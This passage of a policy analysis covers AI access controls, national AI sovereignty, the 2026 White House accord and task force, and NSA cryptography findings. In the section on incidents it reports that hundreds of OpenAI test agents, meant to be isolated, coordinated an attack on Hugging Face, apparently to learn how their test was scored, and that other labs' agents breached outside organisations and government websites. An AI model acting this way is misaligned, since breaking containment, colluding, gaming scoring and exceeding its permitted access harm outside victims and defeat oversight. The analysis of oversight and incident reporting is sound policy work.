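The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published its analysis, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, while both models were still offline. The paper accepts that frontier models deserve some attention from security agencies. But it warns that a few officials and companies decide who may use the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see, and predicts that this will cause fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

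Each developer and government sets its own conditions for access. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate schemes for security researchers, so a researcher one company trusts may have to start again with the other. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers are to give independent testers "appropriate access", but the code does not define the term. Developers have restricted early access since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, but they still have no common standard for doing so.

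RUSI uses "exclusion" to mean that every country except the United States may lose access to American models. It expects these countries to spend more on their own models and to rely more on open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to African and Latin American customers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* similarly warns that strict controls encourage other countries to develop inferior substitutes and buyers to accept them.

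In *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, point to satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Its European allies built their own system, Galileo, because they could not be sure of GPS. Russia and China also invested in alternatives, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

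The law professor Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. This is probably right, since American customers lost the models too. But a European bank deciding whether to depend on an American model needs to know how likely a cut-off is, whatever the motive. The partial relief of 26 June is better evidence of exclusion than the original order, because it restored Mythos 5 to selected American organisations while foreign members of Project Glasswing kept waiting.

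RUSI fears the reverse of regulatory capture, with governments shaping what companies sell rather than companies controlling their regulator. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate alone. A company that the Pentagon has already designated a supply-chain risk cannot easily refuse a request, and its competitors have a commercial reason to agree, because officials may reward them with contracts or trusted status. OpenAI's concession over GPT-5.6 fits this prediction well, but Anthropic's conduct fits less well, since the company publicly disputed the government's account while its models were offline.

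RUSI wants published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a trusted partner. Companies would still face pressure, but could point to the criteria when officials asked for more. Anthropic has begun similar work on jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It proposes to score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. Developers have a motive to make such a scale lenient, so government testers should help to write it.

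### Britain

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. RUSI sees this as a sign of securitisation. The institute continued to publish detailed test results, so the new name is weak evidence of a turn to secrecy. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said his agency was thinking about future AI systems that might escape human control, but stressed that he was not predicting a Hollywood film scenario.

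Britain has excellent researchers and security agencies but no leading developer of its own. Google DeepMind started in London, but its parent company is American. A group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Woodward and Rogoyski describe what may be the same project, an open-weight model that British firms are training on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026.

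Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a cluster for training a frontier model draws some 25 to 35 times as much. Britain's public AI computers can together perform about 21 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the government devoted all of them to one model and achieved 40% of that speed, reaching the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's 2023 order would take

10²⁶ / (21 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 138 days

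Nobody else could use the computers during that time, and the calculation assumes that machines in different places can work together efficiently. Britain could therefore probably train a large model, but calling it "frontier" would be optimistic. The government plans to increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030, though the leading companies will also have grown by then.

### The European Union

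President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The European Commission addressed this risk in its European Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a strategy for European open-source AI tools and a proposed law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, to expand the computing infrastructure that frontier AI needs. The Commission must have started work on such a large package well before June, so the order did not prompt it, though it may have strengthened the case for it.

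The EU also hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI and to build four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 processors each. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that Colossus 2, the largest data centre of Elon Musk's AI company, has about 550,000. Electricity costs European industry roughly twice as much as American industry, which makes each training run more expensive.

The EU would still import the processors, so the United States could restrict those instead of the models. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by one American think tank had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. However, a European data centre gives some protection, because Washington can stop deliveries of new chips but cannot easily switch off chips already running in Germany, whereas it could switch off a model on an American company's servers.

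### Australia

Australian experts were worried about AI before the order. In The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), researchers describe a survey of 64 specialists in AI and governance, which used the method of Britain's National Risk Assessment. The specialists considered five threats:

- AI agents that make things up or are otherwise incompetent
- agents that pursue goals of their own or exceed their authority
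- misuse of open-weight models
- easier access to dangerous abilities, such as making biological weapons
- developers losing control of a model

For each threat, they estimated how bad the harm would be and the chance that it would kill more than nine people or cost more than $20 million within five years. They ranked access to dangerous abilities highest, with a 40–50% chance, and thought it would cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion of damage a year in Australia. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance. Depending on the threat, 78% to 93% of them called the government's measures inadequate.

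A 45% chance over five years is equivalent to about 11% a year, if the risk is the same each year:

1 − (1 − 0.45)^(1/5) ≈ 11%

The 11% figure also includes events that kill ten people, so it is not the chance of hundreds of deaths. The estimates are judgements about events with almost no track record, and specialists in AI risks may be more worried than other experts. The near-agreement that Australia was unprepared is more persuasive because it is partly based on something people can check. The researchers point out that Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and aircraft, but nobody responsible for the risks of general-purpose models.

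The five threats did not include an ally cutting off access. The researchers recommended an Australian institute to test models, wider use of the country's critical infrastructure law, and rules for developers. The institute would also be useful after a cut-off, because the government would need to know quickly which replacement was good enough.

### What countries without a leading developer can do

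Woodward and Rogoyski asked in August 2026 which kinds of independence such countries can afford. They rule out training frontier models at the pace of the leaders. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Matching an existing model gets cheaper, because better methods halve the computation needed about every eight months. Over three years the two trends give

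2^(36/8) ≈ 23 and 2.4³ ≈ 14

A country that took three years to match today's best model would need about a twenty-third of the computation originally used. But by then the best new model would cost about 14 times as much as today's. The country can always build an older model, but to defend itself against a well-equipped attacker it would have to keep up with the newest ones.

They consider four more limited kinds of independence realistic:

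| What a country can build | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data centres to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government cutting off access |
| Legal control over data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign companies |
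| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use a model |

Small countries could share these costs. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve, storing its weights and practising switching to it.

A bank can work out roughly what such a reserve is worth. Suppose that it expects a 10% chance each year of an 18-day cut-off, which would cost it €1 million a day, or €200,000 a day with a weaker model in reserve. The reserve saves it an average of

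0.10 × 18 × €800,000 = €1.44 million a year

This could easily justify renting some computers, but would not come close to justifying a new frontier model. A government should also count wider harms, such as failures in hospitals and power stations, but the conclusion is probably the same for most countries.

Open-weight models also have weaknesses as a backup. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so the weights are useless without a suitable data centre. China may also stop its companies from publishing future models. Reports in July that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models drew protests from Microsoft, Nvidia and a group writing for 179 founders and companies. Downloading the weights early protects against later restrictions, but the stored model will gradually fall behind newer ones.

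An older model is often enough for cyber defence tasks such as sorting through security logs or helping decide which repairs are most urgent. Woodward and Rogoyski think that a country with little money would almost certainly gain more security by improving passwords, updates and monitoring than by training a model, because the AI-assisted attacks seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses.

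The paper's main diplomatic proposal is for governments to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. This would have helped in June, when the United States consulted nobody and exempted no ally. But the paper's example of satellite navigation shows the limits of such promises, since Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington. A guarantee would be more convincing if the developer also placed a copy of its model in an allied country's data centre. That would give foreign spies another place to steal the weights, so the United States would have to trust the ally's security.

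## AI agents that broke into other systems, and the task force led by the intelligence chief, July–December 2026

The export order of June 2026 was a response to what people might do with a model. That summer, AI agents also broke into computers their developers had never meant them to access, so governments had to deal with a danger from the developers' own systems.

### The incidents

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than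 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

For a week after the attack ended, the company running the agents did not know that its agents were responsible. An investigator who could see only the victim's side would have found hundreds of attackers working together, which until then would normally have suggested a state or a large criminal group. If the victim had been an American power company during the war with Iran, officials might well have blamed Iran. Prompt reporting by the developer could prevent that mistake, so it is valuable to a security agency even when the break-in does little damage.

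Other disclosures took longer. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The earliest incident was in April, so the public learned of it at least three months after it happened. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches, and another incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

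One of the mildest cases involved the US government. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said officials had "immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. He did not say who had noticed the applications or when.

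Many of the known incidents happened during tests, in which developers may ask models to hack and then record what they do. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, where they are under less pressure to attack anything but are also monitored less. They do show that a leading developer can lose track of its agents for long enough for them to harm outsiders. This is much less serious than the loss of control that Wasil and colleagues imagined in 2024, since OpenAI contained its agents once it found out.

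*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026), by an intelligence scholar, argues that agencies that use AI agents themselves should watch a model with access to secrets much as they watch a trusted employee.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI company. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Trump prefers the term to "artificial intelligence" and has told the executive branch to use it in official documents.

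*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sums up the commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Czech news site iDNES.cz gives slightly more detail in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do, set up an internal team for this, work with independent auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the team. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

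The accord closely resembles American rules on company accounts. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires listed companies to maintain controls over their financial reporting and to have a committee of independent directors oversee the outside auditor. The act also created a body to inspect the auditors, and chief executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has similar controls, auditors and committees, but no inspections or penalties. There is also no agreed method for auditing whether an agent will stay inside its test environment, whereas accountants have detailed standards for checking a company's books.

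The accord might still gain some legal force through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public. The FTC could bring a case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have the promised controls, but it would have more difficulty pursuing one that openly abandoned its promise.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force under Clayton. His post, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces, names three other leaders:

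- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, although Trump did not mention them in his post. Michael had written the risk assessment behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, so the company now had to discuss its safety failures with a group that included a main opponent in its lawsuits.

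Trump gave the Force the job of keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests. It is also meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations. The announcement mentions no budget, staff or legal powers. Trump had said in September that he would model the new body on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces that Congress created by law and funds every year. The Super Intelligence Force looks much more like a committee whose members keep their other jobs and can use only the powers their own agencies already have.

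The Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. At its first meeting, in October, it set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, led by David Sacks, is to study the risks with help from experts including Nobel laureates.

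Clayton wants a process for companies to report incidents quickly and for officials to coordinate a response. The task force is considering making these reports compulsory. Clayton rejected the idea that developers could blame agents for acting independently. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of agents that hack websites. In a television interview covered by MeriTalk, he also said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat".

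He also wanted "candid and comprehensive" conversations with the companies, which are difficult to combine with police work. Suppose that a company discovers an incident that outsiders have a 30% chance of finding out about, and that it would pay a $100 million penalty if they did. Staying silent then has an expected cost of

0.30 × $100 million = $30 million

A company that cares only about money will report the incident if the penalty after an honest report is below $30 million. The government can therefore encourage reports by punishing concealment much more severely than the incident itself. American aviation has gone further by letting pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. A prompt report usually protects a pilot from a penalty if the mistake was unintentional.

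On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories and agreed on the first deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces how it will introduce internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for the controls are in place, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance |
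| About 1 February 2027 | The Force sends its recommendations to Trump |

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is what went wrong over the summer, so officials seem to have been responding to a real danger rather than just repeating predictions. But an auditor hired on the last day of December would have only a month before the board's review, which is enough time to read the company's procedures but hardly enough to test whether they work. The deadlines Reuters reported came with no limit on how often an agent may escape, and a committee will find it hard to say that a company has failed without one.

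### What the NSA learned about encryption

In late 2026 AI companies also reported discoveries about cryptography to the government. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed findings that affect "the security of some cryptography currently in use".

Anthropic had published one such finding two days earlier, about lattice cryptography, whose security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The government has chosen two lattice methods, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, to replace older methods such as Diffie-Hellman that a large quantum computer could break. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic's research weakened the mathematical case for both methods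 but gave no practical way to break them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company had shown its results to the government and outside cryptographers before publishing them.

At least one other discovery apparently stayed secret. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "there has been a discovery" and described it as new and valid, though he saw no immediate danger. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises German coverage of a Financial Times report, says this was not the finding Anthropic had published. The public does not know which encryption method the discovery weakens or by how much.

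The New York Times and the Financial Times reported that, before its public warning, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted any further work done by small, separate teams that coordinated closely with it. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this as of 4 December, according to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026). The New York Times also reported that the NSA had itself spent months using AI to test encryption standards and kept the results secret.

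The joint statement said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

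The two statements are compatible, because the joint statement denies only that the threat is both immediate and widespread. That is consistent with a threat that is immediate for a few systems, or one that becomes widespread some years later.

They also had different readers. The joint statement was for everyone, while the NSA was mainly advising the operators of classified and military networks, who have to plan much further ahead because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Let s be the number of years that information must stay secret, m the years it takes to replace the encryption, and b the years until someone can break it. Some secrets will leak if

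s + m > b

Suppose b is 15. An agency that must protect an informant's identity for 30 years and needs five years to replace its equipment already has a serious problem, because 30 + 5 is far more than 15. An online shop that must protect card numbers for three years and can update its software in one has 11 years to spare, so the two can reasonably react very differently to the same forecast.

The timing of the NSA's advice also had an ordinary explanation, because a rule it had set before these discoveries requires new equipment for national security systems to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. The agency continued to recommend the lattice methods. It would be unlikely to tell the operators of the most secret American networks to adopt one of them, ML-KEM, if it knew of a practical attack on it. This gives less reassurance about the older methods that the NSA told operators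 to find and remove. However, the agency did not say that anyone had broken them, and none had been approved for those networks.

The reported request for a pause is reasonable if the secret discovery is serious. Replacing encryption takes years, and publishing an attack before then would help thieves and spies more than defenders. Few laboratories could make such a discovery, so the NSA needs only a few companies to cooperate. Physicists in 1940 could similarly keep fission research secret because only a small number of journals were involved. But a pause in America does not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same weakness. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it might want to keep a flaw secret longer than defenders need. An outside group of cryptographers with security clearances, and a set date from which the companies may publish, would reduce that risk.

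The discoveries also made the laboratories more attractive to spies. Philip Reiner, head of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that companies needed to secure their models "like the national security assets they've become" (*NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

### An intelligence chief or a civilian regulator

The encryption discoveries are a good argument for having an intelligence chief coordinate AI policy. The companies needed someone who could receive a dangerous secret, judge it against what foreign states can do, and warn the operators of classified networks. A civilian regulator would have had to ask the NSA for most of this. Clayton already oversees the agencies that know how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which he names as competitors, use AI. He also has direct access to Trump and could start immediately, while Congress might take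 years to create a new regulator.

The administration argues more broadly that America must stay ahead in AI while making companies deal with the harm they cause. KUNR reports that Clayton opposed calls for a pause because other countries would continue developing AI. This is a strong argument against America pausing alone, but it isn't a reason to put an intelligence chief in charge. A civilian regulator could also require incident reports without stopping development.

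An intelligence chief is less suited to handling the AI agents' break-ins than the encryption findings. The most important evidence is in the developers' records, which intelligence agencies mostly cannot legally collect without the companies' consent. Clayton therefore depends on what the companies choose to tell him, and his office cannot fine them for leaving something out. The victims may also be ordinary businesses and hospitals, which need warnings they can read without a security clearance, and an agency used to secrecy may publish too little for them.

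The Force's two purposes may also conflict. Finding an American model unsafe could delay it and help a foreign competitor, so officials who want to preserve America's lead have a reason to be lenient. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

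Clayton has some useful experience for the job, having overseen rules that make companies disclose risks to investors when he was chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. ETV Bharat points out, however, that he has no background in the technology industry. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes praise of him as "hyper-competent". But choosing a good person does not make up for missing powers, and the next Director may know nothing about company disclosure.

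Senator Warner had less confidence in Clayton. In July he said he would vote against confirming Clayton as Director of National Intelligence because Clayton's testimony had disappointed him, according to CBS News' *Mark Warner says he will vote against Trump pick Jay Clayton*. The Force was created more than two months later, so Warner was not objecting to an intelligence chief controlling AI policy. His distrust still matters because he sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, one of the few outside bodies that can check classified work.

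Dividing the work would probably be best. The intelligence chief could handle foreign threats and classified discoveries, while a civilian body such as CAISI, if given more staff and new legal powers, could receive incident reports and publish the lessons. The FTC could investigate companies that misled the public. Ferguson's place on the Force makes this cooperation easier, but he and Clayton report to a President who does not want to slow the industry down.

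### Seeing inside automated research

AI models do a growing share of the work of developing new models. If this makes research much faster, a company could have far more capable models than the government expects, and might use them internally for months before releasing anything. Pre-release tests would then come too late to warn officials. In a 2026 open letter, employees of AI companies called for governments to "pace" frontier AI development.

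Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to this letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They see empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much it would speed up AI or whether slowing it would do more good than harm. They therefore looked for measures that would have little downside even if the danger never appeared, would not penalise the more cautious companies or countries, and would be hard for officials or large companies to misuse.

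Their first recommendations would help the government and the public see what is happening inside the companies. They want more information about five subjects:

- what is driving general progress in AI
- which research tasks AI can now do
- how far each company has automated its research
- how each company manages the risks, and what has gone wrong
- the documents that set out how each company wants its models to behave

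They would let companies decide whether to disclose the first three, but want Congress to require more openness about risk management, incidents and the documents on behaviour, and to protect whistleblowers. Companies would make most of this information public and give only the most sensitive details to the government alone. They argue that leading American and Chinese companies already know the industry's general technical trends, so publishing these would reveal little. They also note that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020.

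Voluntary disclosure is likely to fail where it would be most useful. A company whose models have suddenly made its research five times faster has a strong commercial reason to keep quiet, while one that has made little progress has little to lose by saying so. The government could require companies to report on research automation confidentially, without revealing their methods to competitors. Foreign spies could steal these reports, but a few figures about the speed of research are less valuable to them than the methods or the model weights.

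Two bills from the summer of 2026 would have made some reporting compulsory. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to explain publicly how it assesses risks before using a model internally. The developer would also have to periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from that use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that a company never releases, including one that shows, without prompting, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Covering unreleased models would help fill a gap that Wasil and colleagues found in the reporting requirement of Biden's 2023 order.

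A 72-hour limit would have made little difference to the first warning about Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It could have helped much more with incidents that a company knew about but disclosed months later. To find out sooner when their agents are responsible, companies have to monitor them better, which the accord's internal controls are supposed to achieve.

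The periodic reports would also need to be frequent. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI's cyber abilities at about five months. At that rate, abilities would grow between quarterly and between yearly reports by factors of

2^(3/5) ≈ 1.5 and 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

A yearly report could be badly out of date before the next one arrived. Congress would also have to define "materially". If the definition covers any model that saves programmers a few hours a week, officials will receive reports about nearly every new model and may overlook the important one. A clearer rule might require a report when a company estimates that AI has doubled the speed of its research, though companies would still measure speed differently.

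### What the midterm elections may change

Following the November 2026 midterm elections, a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act or the AI Incident Reporting Act has not become law by then, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again. The task force's recommendations are due about four weeks later, early enough to influence any new versions.

A change in party control in Congress would affect oversight before it affected the law. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But the party with a majority in one chamber controls that chamber's committees, which can call witnesses and demand documents without his agreement. A committee could ask for the unpublished rules of the NSA's testing scheme, the auditors' findings under the accord, or a list of incidents that companies reported privately. House Democrats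 were already signalling an aggressive tone on AI, according to a CyberScoop headline.

Congress could also fund staff at CAISI to handle incident reports, or give the Force a budget on condition that it publishes its work. Compulsory incident reporting probably has the best chance of becoming law, because Clayton is considering it and it would not require anyone to stop developing AI. The two parties may find it harder to agree on who should receive the reports and how much of them the public should see.
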